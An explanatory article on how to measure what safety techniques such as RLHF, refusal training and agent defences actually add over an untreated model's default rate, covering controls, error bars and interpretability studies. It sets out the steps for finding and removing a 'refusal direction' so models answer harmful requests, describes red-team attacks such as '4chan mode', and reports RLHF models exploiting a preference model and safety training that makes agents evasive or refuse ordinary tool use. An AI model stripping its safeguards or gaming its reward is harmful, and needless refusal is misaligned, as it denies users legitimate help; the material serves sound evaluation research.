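# Crediting safety techniques with harmlessness the base model already had

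## What it means to credit a safety technique with a change

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, can produce harmful output such as abuse, working malware or help with a weapon. Developers and researchers use various techniques to make this rarer, and usually report the result as a safety score, for example the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmlessly. To work out how much of that score the technique produced, they also need the same model's score without the technique, because the model may already have answered most of the requests harmlessly. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who would have recovered anyway, and handle it by including an untreated group.

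### From pretraining to deployment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, and some filter out harmful material. In the next stage, pretraining, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no fixed role. If a user types a question, a base model may answer it, or it may continue the text as a forum thread in which nobody answers. To get assistant-like replies, researchers have to show it what a conversation looks like. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) did this by placing one example of a three-turn conversation before the user's message. They called the result "a baseline or control model"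 because it had no explicit safety measure.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning) and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects what human raters prefer. Post-training also includes refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down harmful requests, including disguised ones. Unlearning also changes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but it is meant to suppress knowledge of a subject, such as biological weapons. Monitors don't change the weights. They check the deployed model's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity, and the developer can block or log whatever they flag.

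Each of these techniques therefore acts on a model that earlier stages have already shaped, and the right "untreated model" depends on the technique. For a monitor, it is the same system with the monitor switched off. For refusal training, the base model is a poor comparison because it also lacks everything else that post-training adds. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) describes the ideal comparison for refusal training as a "helpful-only" model, trained without any safety data but with its original capabilities intact.

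### Treated rate minus default rate

The default rate is how often the untreated model behaves safely on a test. A technique's effect is the treated model's safe rate on the same test minus the default rate, in percentage points.

Suppose a developer sends a model the same 1,000 harmful prompts before and after some safety training. The model replies harmlessly to 800 of them before the training and 950 after. The headline figure is 95%, but the default rate is 80%, so the training's effect is 15 percentage points. Anyone who credits the training with the whole 95% overstates its effect more than sixfold. The effect is still sizable, because the training cut harmful replies by three quarters, from 200 to 50.

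A technique that moves a different model from 60% to 90% cuts harmful replies from 400 to 100. That is again a three-quarters reduction, but the gain is 30 points, twice as large as before, even though the final rate is lower. Both measures are valid. The gain in points is the number of harmful replies prevented per hundred harmful requests. The share of harmful replies removed shows how well the technique works on the cases that were still going wrong. It also allows a fairer comparison between models with different starting points, since no technique can add more than 20 points to a model that starts at 80%. Calculating either measure requires the rates before and after the technique was applied, so the 95% alone doesn't show what the technique contributed.

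A base model can already be safe in most cases before a safety technique is applied. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tests two variants, SRP and SRP-Hint, of a method that builds regular safety reflections into pretraining. Attacks on the ordinary base model succeeded in only 9.89% of cases, so it was already safe in about 90%. SRP lowered the attack success rate to 2.92%, and SRP-Hint lowered it to 1.01%. These gains are modest in percentage points but large as shares of the remaining harm.

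*AgentBoundary* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison than most, using AI agents that can call tools. The bare and treated agents have the same model, prompt, tools and judges, and differ only in Aligner, a component that corrects the agent's reasoning at the moment of decision. On the cases that the benchmark classes as boundary-critical, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 97.0% for safety with Aligner, and GPT-5.5 scored 99.5% both with and without it.

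| Comparison | Default rate | Treated rate | Effect (points) | Share of harm removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example | 80% | 95% | 15 | 75% |
| Second example | 60% | 90% | 30 | 75% |
| SRP, *Beyond Safe Data* | 90.1% | 97.1% | 7.0 | 70% |
| SRP-Hint, *Beyond Safe Data* | 90.1% | 99.0% | 8.9 | 90% |
| Aligner on DeepSeek V4 Flash, *AgentBoundary* | 82.2% | 97.0% | 14.8 | 83% |
| Aligner on GPT-5.5, *AgentBoundary* | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0% |

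Across all the benchmark's cases, GPT-5.5 with Aligner scored 95.5% for safety, which looks respectable until one learns that the bare agent had done 3.9 points better. (Aligner was not useless on this model. It raised GPT-5.5's usefulness on boundary-critical cases by 29.1 points.)

A default rate depends on the model, the test and the scoring method. *SafeEvo* (2026) found that models that had only been pretrained refused between 15% and 48% of harmful queries. That is far below the 90% in *Beyond Safe Data*, but the 90% measures how often models failed to produce harmful output, which a model can easily do without refusing.

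### How sure the difference is

Both rates come from a sample of prompts, and another sample would give somewhat different rates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a rate p on n independent prompts as √(p(1−p)/n). With 100 prompts per arm, the standard error is 4.0 points for the untreated model at 80% and 2.2 points for the treated model at 95%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 4.6 points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 9 points, so the 15-point effect could plausibly be anything from 6 to 24 points. This shows that the technique helps but leaves the size of the effect uncertain. With 1,000 prompts per arm, the interval shrinks to about plus or minus 3 points.

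If both models get the same prompts, Miller recommends comparing them prompt by prompt. This can narrow the interval without adding prompts, because the same prompts tend to be hard for different models. In the 100-prompt case, the interval narrows to about plus or minus 7 if the treated model safely handles every prompt that the untreated model handled safely.

Prompts that come in families widen the interval instead, since twenty paraphrases of one request are not twenty independent tests. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to a published interval of plus or minus 9,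 the true interval would be plus or minus 15 to 22, wide enough that the effect in the example could be zero.

Many evaluations don't include a confidence interval. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, says the dominant practice is to report one accuracy number per model and declare the model with the higher number better. When he reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on a general-knowledge test, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

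### Controls, ablations and harmless prompts

The difference between two rates measures the technique's effect only if nothing else differs between the two arms. A control condition is a comparison arm that differs from the treated arm only in the ingredient whose effect the researcher claims to measure.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares current research on "scheming" by AI systems (the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers recorded the most impressive signs they saw without asking how often such signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction with his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped for.

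An experiment can have a control and still vary the wrong thing. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, in which researchers told models either to give wrong answers to dangerous questions or to answer correctly. The models told to underperform did so, but they would also have done so if they were simply following instructions, which is much less worrying.

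Many techniques combine several changes, such as a new dataset, a new training objective and a longer training run. The headline comparison measures their combined effect. An ablation removes one component and measures again; *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) treats the gap between the full system and the reduced one as that component's contribution. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that machine learning papers too often propose many changes without proper ablations, when sometimes just one change accounts for the improvement. They also warned that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method.

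Latent behaviour is behaviour that the untreated model can produce when suitably prompted but does not show by default. Suppose the model with the 80% default rate reaches 90% when a paragraph of safety instructions is added before each request. The training that takes it to 95% still has an effect of 15 points over the default, but it is only 5 points better than adding those instructions.

Finally, a technique can change how a model treats every prompt, harmful or not. Suppose that all the harmless replies in the worked example were refusals, so the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 80% to 95%. Suppose its refusal rate on harmless prompts also rose, from 2% to 12%. Much of the improvement may then come from a general reluctance to answer. Difference-in-differences, a method economists use to evaluate policies, accounts for this by subtracting the change on harmless prompts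 from the change on harmful ones. Here that is 15 minus 10, which leaves 5 percentage points specific to harmful prompts.

The method relies on general reluctance raising the refusal rates for both kinds of prompt by the same number of points. This is doubtful because the rate for harmful prompts could rise by only 20 points. The 5 points are therefore a rough figure, but a much better guide than the 15 to whether the model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

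*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examined two kinds of defence training meant to teach an agent to spot attacks in the material its tools return. Agents trained with SecAlign refused to use their tools in 46 to 47% of cases, and agents trained with StruQ produced invalid actions in 69 to 71%. These failures happened before any tool had returned anything, so there was no attack to detect yet. An agent that cannot start its task will fall for few attacks, so the defence would look effective in a test that included only attacks.

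### Base-rate neglect

Psychologists call it base-rate neglect when people judge a case without considering how common the outcome is in general. Kahneman and Tversky gave the classic demonstration in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told one group that a set of 100 personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. Both groups read the same five sketches and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. By Bayes' rule, which combines prior odds with new evidence, the odds for each sketch should have been 5.44 times as high in the second group. A sketch that deserved 50% in the first group therefore deserved about 84% in the second. The average estimates were 50% and 55%.

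When people were given no sketch, they used the base rate correctly and answered 30% and 70%. But when Kahneman and Tversky gave them a sketch written to carry no information about the man's profession, they ignored the base rate, and the typical answer in both groups was 50%.

Two versions of the mistake matter for AI safety. The first is reading a treated model's score without asking how the untreated model behaves, as when someone sees the 95% and never asks about the 80%. The second is ignoring how rare misbehaviour is when interpreting a monitor's alarms. If misbehaviour is rare enough, even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms.

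The same paper describes instructors at a flight school who praised each well-executed manoeuvre and noticed that the next attempt was typically worse. They concluded that praise did harm. But performance varies between attempts, so a more ordinary attempt usually follows an exceptionally good one, whatever the instructor does. A developer can make the same mistake by collecting the prompts on which a model did worst, training the model, testing it again on those prompts, and crediting the training with all of the improvement. A model's replies vary from run to run, so some of the failures would have disappeared without training. Running the model on those prompts a second time before training would show how many.

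### Three claims that papers run together

A high safety score alone supports at most the claim that the model is safe. It does not support the claims that the technique made the model safe or that only this technique could have done so.

*The model is safe* is a claim about the treated model alone, so testing it doesn't require an untreated model for comparison, but the test must be demanding. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that ordinary AI research has to show that a system can do something, while safety research has to show that a system will not do something even when people try to make it. On this view, the interesting part of a 99.9% score is the 0.1% of cases that failed. The model in the worked example gave 50 harmful replies to 1,000 prompts, so it is not safe if the harm is at all serious, however good the training was.

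The claim that a technique made a model safe is about the difference the technique made, so supporting it requires the default rate and a suitable control condition. The claim can be false even when the model is safe. For example, GPT-5.5 with Aligner was very safe on the boundary-critical cases, but Aligner contributed nothing to that. A technique can also have an effect of 30 points and still leave a model that nobody should deploy.

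The claim that *only this technique could have made the model safe* requires a comparison with the alternatives, including simple ones such as a written instruction. Papers seldom state this claim outright, but they imply it whenever they present a method as what a safe model needs. Work by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how the claim can fail. Training on a small set of chat transcripts, in which the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma, brought the rate of misaligned behaviour to zero on a test where the model itself acts through tools. Training on quite different material also improved alignment, whether documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written principles for the model) or stories about AIs behaving admirably.

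### Why an untreated model may be harmless

A base model can give harmless replies 80% of the time by default because it declines harmful requests, fails to understand them, or is incapable of carrying them out. Most people have declining in mind when they call a model safe, though Ganguli and colleagues point out that a model can be harmless simply by refusing to be helpful. Failure to understand is common in base models that have not seen the format of a conversation. They produce unrelated text, which the scorer records as harmless because it contains nothing dangerous. An incapable model goes along with the request but does it badly, for example by writing malware that does not run.

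Summerfield and colleagues draw the underlying distinction as one between propensity, the tendency to attempt an act, and capability, the ability to perform it. Most safety scores combine the two. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, kept them apart. They gave coding agents control of a robot arm, mostly in simulation, on 36 tasks where the instruction was harmful, where a harmless instruction was dangerous in the situation, or where a third party had planted instructions in something the agent read. They sorted the outcomes into harm done, refusal, and failed attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra at its low reasoning setting reached an unsafe outcome in 72% of cases, so a conventional safety score would have been 28%. None of that 28% was refusal. No model refused anything in any setting, and every harmless outcome was an agent trying and failing. At the high reasoning setting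 the unsafe rate was 94%. (With so few tasks, the rise of 22 points carries an interval of roughly plus or minus 17.)

Counting refusals does not fully solve the problem, because an agent that is unable to do a task can look like it is refusing. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) found that agents can appear safer on more complex tasks because the tasks exceed their ability to plan, and their failures show up as refusals.

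The reason for a default rate affects how long it will last. If the untreated model declined 800 of the 1,000 prompts, a more capable successor might well decline them too. If it tried to answer them but failed, the default rate will probably fall as models improve. The same technique would then have more harm to prevent, and a measurement on the older model would no longer be much use.

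## Reinforcement learning from human feedback tested against a plain model

One of the first large tests of RLHF as a safety technique included an untreated model. Between November 2021 and June 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowdworkers to try to make language models say harmful things, a practice called red teaming. The workers made 38,961 attempts against three versions of a model with safety measures and one without. The models are weak by today's standards, but the experiment is still useful because each version helps prevent a different mistake.

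### The arms, the attackers and the two measures

All four arms used the same pretrained language models. The plain model was given only the single example conversation described earlier. The prompted model was given 14 examples in which the assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. In the third arm, rejection sampling, the prompted model wrote 16 replies and the worker saw only the two that a preference model scored highest. The preference model is a second language model that Anthropic had trained on people's choices between pairs of replies, and it gives higher scores to replies that people are likely to find less harmful. In the RLHF arm, the prompted model was trained further, with the same preference model supplying the reward.

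The arms build on one another, so comparing the prompted model with the plain one isolates the effect of the longer prompt. Comparing either of the other two arms with the prompted model shows what the preference model adds by picking among finished replies or by changing the weights.

Each arm came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The 52B prompted model received far more attacks than the others because Anthropic needed those conversations to train the preference model.

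| Attacks on each model | 2.7B | 13B | 52B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling (best of 16) | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| RLHF | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

The 324 workers all lived in the United States, and most came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. They chose their own topics, and most conversations lasted one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave the worker two chances to get a harmful reply.

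Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they faced. Without random assignment, one model might have faced the best attackers and looked less safe for that reason alone. Blinding matters because the workers graded their own success. Someone who knew they were attacking a safety-trained model might give up early or count a mildly rude reply as a success.

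After each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful), and these ratings were one of the two outcome measures. Most ratings were close to 0 or 4, and workers reported success in about 35% of attacks overall.

The other measure came from the preference model, which scored each reply in light of the conversation so far. The lowest score became the harmlessness score for the whole conversation, so one very harmful reply counted even if the rest were fine. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built these preference models and how to read their scores. If two replies have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), which is about 73% when A leads by one point and 88% when it leads by two.

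### What each arm adds to the result

The 14-example prompt made no discernible difference. Workers had about as much success against the prompted model as against the plain one, and the two models' harmlessness scores were close, though the plain model scored better at 52B.

Rejection sampling was the hardest to attack at every size. RLHF models became more harmless as they grew, according to the preference model, while the other arms stayed flat. At 52B, RLHF had drawn level with rejection sampling. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. (The paper plots these averages without tabulating them, so the order of the arms is clearer than the size of the gaps.)

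Neither method made the models safe. With both, a small share of conversations were still very harmful, and Anthropic's staff found attacks that are absent from the workers' data. For example, the RLHF model produced offensive text when they asked it to enter "4chan mode".

Without a plain model in the experiment, the prompted model would have been the natural baseline. Earlier tests had suggested that the prompt worked, so readers would have assumed that this baseline was already safer than an untreated model. They would have thought RLHF was adding to the prompt's protection, when the prompt had no measurable effect in this experiment.

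The plain model and RLHF differ in both the 14 examples and the training, so comparing only those two would have left open whether the examples explained the difference in results. Including the prompted model rules out that explanation.

Without the rejection sampling comparison, reinforcement learning would have received all the credit at 52B. Rejection sampling reached the same score without changing the prompted model's weights. It can only choose among replies that the prompted model already produces, so some of those must have been harmless. They need not have been common. If each reply had a 30% chance of being harmless, at least two of the 16 would be harmless 97% of the time, and a preference model that always recognised harmless replies could select one. Both methods use the same preference model, and the human choices behind it seem to account for the result.

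Testing only one model size would also have been misleading. RLHF looks as good as rejection sampling at 52B but clearly worse at 2.7B, though both methods use the same preference model.

The experiment lacked one useful control, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a reward that ignores harm. Bai and colleagues supply it, finding that models trained by RLHF for helpfulness alone were far easier to red-team than models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Whether RLHF makes a model harmless therefore depends on what the people giving feedback choose to reward.

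### Why the prompt had looked effective

The null result for the prompt surprised Anthropic. Askell, Bai and colleagues had introduced the same prompt in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) and found that it helped. Two of them had written it without much optimisation, and none of the prompt's 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

On a fixed set of about 200 comparisons, the prompt made models more accurate at choosing the better of two ready-made replies, including on the questions about harm. In a second test on fixed inputs, models continued 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, and an automatic detector scored the toxicity of the results. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt, but toxicity tended to fall as models grew when the prompt was used.

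Ganguli and colleagues suggest that fixed openings are less adversarial than a person who is trying to cause trouble. The toxicity test also averages over replies, whereas an attacker who sees two replies a turn for four turns has eight chances to get one harmful reply. Suppose a prompt halves the chance of a harmful reply from 30% to 15%. The average falls by 50%, but the chance of at least one harmful reply in eight falls only from 94% to 73%, if the replies are independent. A real attacker also adapts, which should reduce the prompt's benefit further.

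The two studies also had different untreated models, which may matter just as much. The untreated model had no prompt in the toxicity test and one example conversation in the red-teaming experiment. One example may be enough to make a model act as a polite assistant, in which case the other 13 would add little. Askell and colleagues did try a one-example prompt in a test where people chose the more helpful and honest model, and it seemed to do somewhat worse. They did not include that prompt in their toxicity test, so those results cannot separate the effect of 14 good examples from the effect of any dialogue at all.

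The measures of harm also differed. A toxicity detector flags offensive language, so polite advice on how to burgle a house would pass, but the red-teaming workers could count that advice as a successful attack. Both findings can therefore be true: the prompt made a bare language model less toxic, but it didn't make a model with one example conversation harder to attack.

### Evasiveness scored as harmlessness

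Rejection sampling led, but its replies tended to be harmless by being evasive. Neither outcome measure penalised evasion much, because an attack that got "I can't answer that" counted as a failure, and the preference model had learned from data that favoured such answers.

Bai and colleagues trace the problem to how Anthropic collected the data. During red teaming, workers always picked the more harmful of two replies. This is a good way to explore failures, but it mostly teaches a preference model what to avoid. The model learns little about how to reply well to a harmful request, so a flat refusal is probably enough for a very good score. At an earlier stage of the project, many RLHF models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

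In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) changed the scoring by telling workers to choose, between two equally harmless replies, the one that engaged with the request and explained its objections. They then compared a model trained by RLHF only for helpfulness with one also trained for harmlessness, and found a much smaller harmlessness gap than in Anthropic's earlier comparison. The second model's harmlessness rating fell late in training, and the team suspected this was because the model was becoming more evasive.

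Some of the earlier gap therefore probably came from rewarding models for not answering. How much is unclear, because the team had also switched to a different supplier of workers and started from improved pretrained models. Harmlessness training still had an effect. The team trained a model to predict attackers' 0-to-4 success ratings and used it to score replies to 64 held-out prompts. By this measure, the helpful-only model became more harmful during training, while the model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness became less harmful.

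Newer training methods change the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) introduced *safe-completion* training, which penalises unsafe output according to its severity and rewards helpfulness when the output complies with the policy. The previous method rewarded the model based on whether it correctly refused.

Ganguli and colleagues could have checked for a general reluctance to answer by also sending harmless requests to all four arms.

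### A scorer that had also trained the models

The experiment used the same preference model to select replies in the rejection-sampling arm, supply the reward for RLHF, and score all four arms. This gives the rejection-sampling and RLHF arms an unfair advantage.

Suppose the preference model's score had nothing to do with harm. With rejection sampling, workers would still see the two highest-scoring replies out of 16. If scores are normally distributed, those two average about 1.5 standard deviations above a typical reply. Rejection sampling would then beat the plain model on this measure without preventing any harm. RLHF has a similar advantage because it trains the model to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they explicitly trained the RLHF model to do well on this measure.

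Bai and colleagues had already looked for this problem in their own RLHF runs. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, then used one to train RLHF models and the other to score them independently. The two preference models' scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the one used in training gave higher scores than the held-out one. The RLHF models had learned to exploit quirks of one preference model that the other didn't share. The held-out model is still a lenient check, since both halves of the data came from the same pool of workers and may contain the same mistakes.

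The workers' ratings are a more independent check than the preference model's scores. Rejection sampling was the hardest to attack on both measures, and the prompt made no difference on either. Only the preference model's scores show RLHF improving steadily with size.

That improvement may still be real, because the workers' ratings are noisy enough to hide a moderate trend. Three reviewers read 500 conversations with the 52B prompted model and 500 with the 52B RLHF model. Their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success or failure. Blind reviews of conversations from all four arms would have been clearer evidence than either measure.

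### Who attacked, and when

About 80% of the attacks came from about 50 workers. Random assignment balances the arms less well with so few people, because a few strong attackers can shift an arm's average. One person's attacks also tend to resemble each other. Some workers used a template, asking for an insulting term that started with a given letter and referred to some group, then changing the letter and the group. Mechanical Turk paid them per set of five conversations, so they earned more per hour by working faster.

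Ganguli and colleagues therefore reanalysed the results with a statistical model that estimates each worker's skill separately. The model also adjusts for the platform and for how harmful the worker's stated plan was, and the main results held.

The unequal sample sizes are a smaller problem. If 35% of attacks succeed, the standard error is 0.4 points for the 52B prompted model and 1.3 points for the 52B plain model. The 95% interval for the difference is about plus or minus 2.6 points, nearly all of it due to the plain model's smaller sample. Even if that interval doubled because attacks by the same worker are similar, a ten-point drop in the success rate from the prompt should have been visible.

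The timing of the attacks is harder to dismiss. The rejection-sampling and RLHF models could not be built until attacks on the prompted model had produced data for the preference model, so many of those attacks must be older than any attack on the RLHF model. Bai and colleagues think the quality of their workers probably improved during the project. If so, the RLHF model faced better attackers, and the comparison understates its advantage. The reanalysis adjusts for worker, plan and platform, but not for date.

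### Later studies with a before and after

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test of Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent with 70 billion parameters. The test used a prompted model as its baseline and did not include a plain one. Raters tried to make each model break a particular rule, such as not giving financial advice, and then judged whether they had succeeded. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both led to fewer violations than the prompt alone. The best version, which combined reinforcement learning with choosing the best of eight replies, broke the rule in 8% of conversations.

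People did the judging, so this result avoids the shared-scorer problem and makes a real effect of RLHF at Anthropic more plausible. But training did not help with the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues noted that their prompted baseline produced harmful language only rarely or when users provoked it, so a test with ordinary conversations would have left little for the training to improve.

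In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four small models on Anthropic's published preference data and tested them at each stage. Toxicity barely changed. One reason may be that 5.7% of the replies people had preferred were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. The models got better at recognising immoral actions, missing 56.8% of them before training and 38.3% or 40.3% afterwards, depending on the algorithm. But their agreement with stereotyped statements rose from below 40% to over 80%, mostly during supervised fine-tuning.

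The improvement and the deterioration could have the same cause. In the morality test, models judged whether an action was against human morality. Every action was wrong, so "yes" was always correct. The stereotype test measured how often a model said "yes" to a biased statement. A model that had become more likely to say "yes" would do better on the first test and worse on the second. Adding morally acceptable actions to the morality test would show whether the models had learned to tell right from wrong.

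Accuracy on a test of truthfulness also fell by an average of 25%. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF makes models more indifferent to the truth. But both studies measured the effect of RLHF on models with at most 8 billion parameters. In Anthropic's experiments, RLHF improved large models' scores on the same truthfulness test, and the improvement grew with model size.

More recent work often replaces RLHF with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the same kind of human choices without a separate preference model. DPO doesn't reliably make models safer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts at DPO on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, none of which stopped it from complying with harmful requests. The paper warns that the training metrics can look perfect while behaviour does not change at all. In *OOD-MMSafe* (2026), DPO on either of two safety datasets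 made one model worse at noticing hidden hazards. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.58 to 0.49 with one dataset and to 0.30 with the other.

The most detailed recent comparison is *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), which tested OLMo 3 7B on two sets of harmful requests. OLMo 3 7B is an open model with public checkpoints from each stage of training. It comes in an Instruct version and a Think version, which reasons at length before answering. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

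| Unsafe answers, OLMo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

On SORRY-Bench, supervised fine-tuning made the model 36.0 points safer than the base model. DPO then made it less safe, and reinforcement learning recovered only part of the loss, so the finished Instruct model was 35.1 points safer than the base model. Someone who compared only the base and finished models might credit reinforcement learning with much of that gain. On AILuminate, DPO and reinforcement learning together made the model 5 points less safe. The stages used different data and objectives, so these figures apply only to this recipe and can't be used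 to rank the methods.

Latif and colleagues also tested versions in which reinforcement learning was applied directly to the base model. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the version trained to follow instructions and 55.7% for the version trained on general tasks. Reinforcement learning made the same base model much safer or considerably less safe, depending on the data and the reward.

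## Refusal training and base models that already refuse

Before any post-training, OLMo 3 7B gave safe answers to 61% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. Some of those answers may have been refusals, and others may have been harmless only because the model misunderstood the request. Refusal training is supposed to teach a model to decline, so its effect depends on how often the base model already declines. In 2024 many researchers assumed that base models almost never decline, because pretraining only teaches a model to continue text.

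### Three base models and 100 harmful requests

In September 2024, four interpretability researchers checked this assumption on Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and on a chat version of each (Vicuna, for LLaMA 1). They sent every model the same 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

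The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Chat training therefore raised the refusal rate by 42 percentage points, about four fifths of the 52 points it could have added.

Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, so the difference-in-differences is still 42 points (42 minus 0), and there is no sign that chat training made the models more reluctant in general. But these harmless requests were easy, because they came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions such as listing the health benefits of yoga. A harder control would use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

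With 300 answers per arm, the 95% interval on the effect is about plus or minus 7 points if the answers are independent. The small number of models is a bigger limitation, since an average over three models is weak evidence about the effect in a fourth.

The 42 points also reflect everything in chat training, of which refusal training is only a part. For one pair, LLaMA 1 and Vicuna, the prompt may have contributed too. Vicuna's standard prompt opens by describing a helpful, polite AI assistant, and the researchers left that description out for LLaMA 1 so that the base model couldn't take hints from it.

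### Moving the refusal direction between models

Refusal rates can't show whether chat training strengthened something in the base model or built something new. To find out, the four researchers used a method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024).

At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Arditi and colleagues look for a direction in these numbers that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers:

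1. They run the model on harmful and harmless requests, record the activations at one layer and token position, and average each group.
2. They subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, which gives a candidate direction r.
3. They repeat this for every layer and for several positions just before the answer begins.
4. They test the candidates on other requests and keep the one that best switches refusal on and off while changing little else.

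To induce refusal, they add r to the activations x at the layer r came from. To suppress refusal, they remove the part of x along r at every layer, replacing x with x − (x·r̂)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Their difference r is then (4, 0). Adding r to a harmless request at (1, 3) gives (5, 3), whose first number matches the harmful average. Removing the direction sets the first number to 0, which turns (5, 3) into (0, 3), so the model can no longer use that number to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

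In all 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested, adding the "refusal direction" made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer many harmful requests they would normally refuse. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The name "refusal direction" describes what happens when researchers change the direction. As Arditi and colleagues point out, it may represent something like "harm" or "danger".

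The four researchers used 32 pairs of requests to extract one direction from each base model and another from its chat version, then applied both to the base model. Adding either direction made the base models refuse over 88% of harmful requests and start refusing harmless ones too. Removing either direction from the Qwen and Gemma base models nearly eliminated their refusals. The researchers concluded that chat training in these two families had reinforced a refusal mechanism the base models already had.

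The experiment supports part of that conclusion. If adding a direction from the chat model makes the base model refuse, the base model must already be able to turn that direction into a refusal, so chat training didn't have to create this ability. If removing the direction stops the base model's own refusals, those refusals depended on it. But for Qwen and Gemma the researchers intervened only in the base models, so the results would look the same if chat training had strengthened the existing mechanism and also built a second one.

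### The opposite transfer mostly fails

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the test in the other direction, from base model to chat model. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's Instruct version of it, and a version that other developers trained from the same base using only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each figure comes from 100 requests, again with phrase matching.

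| Requests refused | Base | SFT | Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, no change | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, model's own direction removed | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful, base model's direction removed | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless, no change | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, model's own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless, base model's direction added | 59% | 85% | 8% |

Removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction stops it from refusing, but removing the base model's direction hardly changes its behavior. The two directions also have very little in common geometrically. Du and colleagues report the same conclusion for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the two models in which transfer from chat to base had worked so well.

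This could mean that chat training builds a new mechanism, or that the base model's direction is a bad estimate. Removing it from the base model lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%, which could easily be chance with 100 requests. If the direction doesn't capture how the base model refuses, its failure in the Instruct model is weak evidence about whether that model still uses the old mechanism. The method can detect something that survives training, though. Du and colleagues also extracted a direction separating true statements from false ones, and that one was similar in all three models and transferred well.

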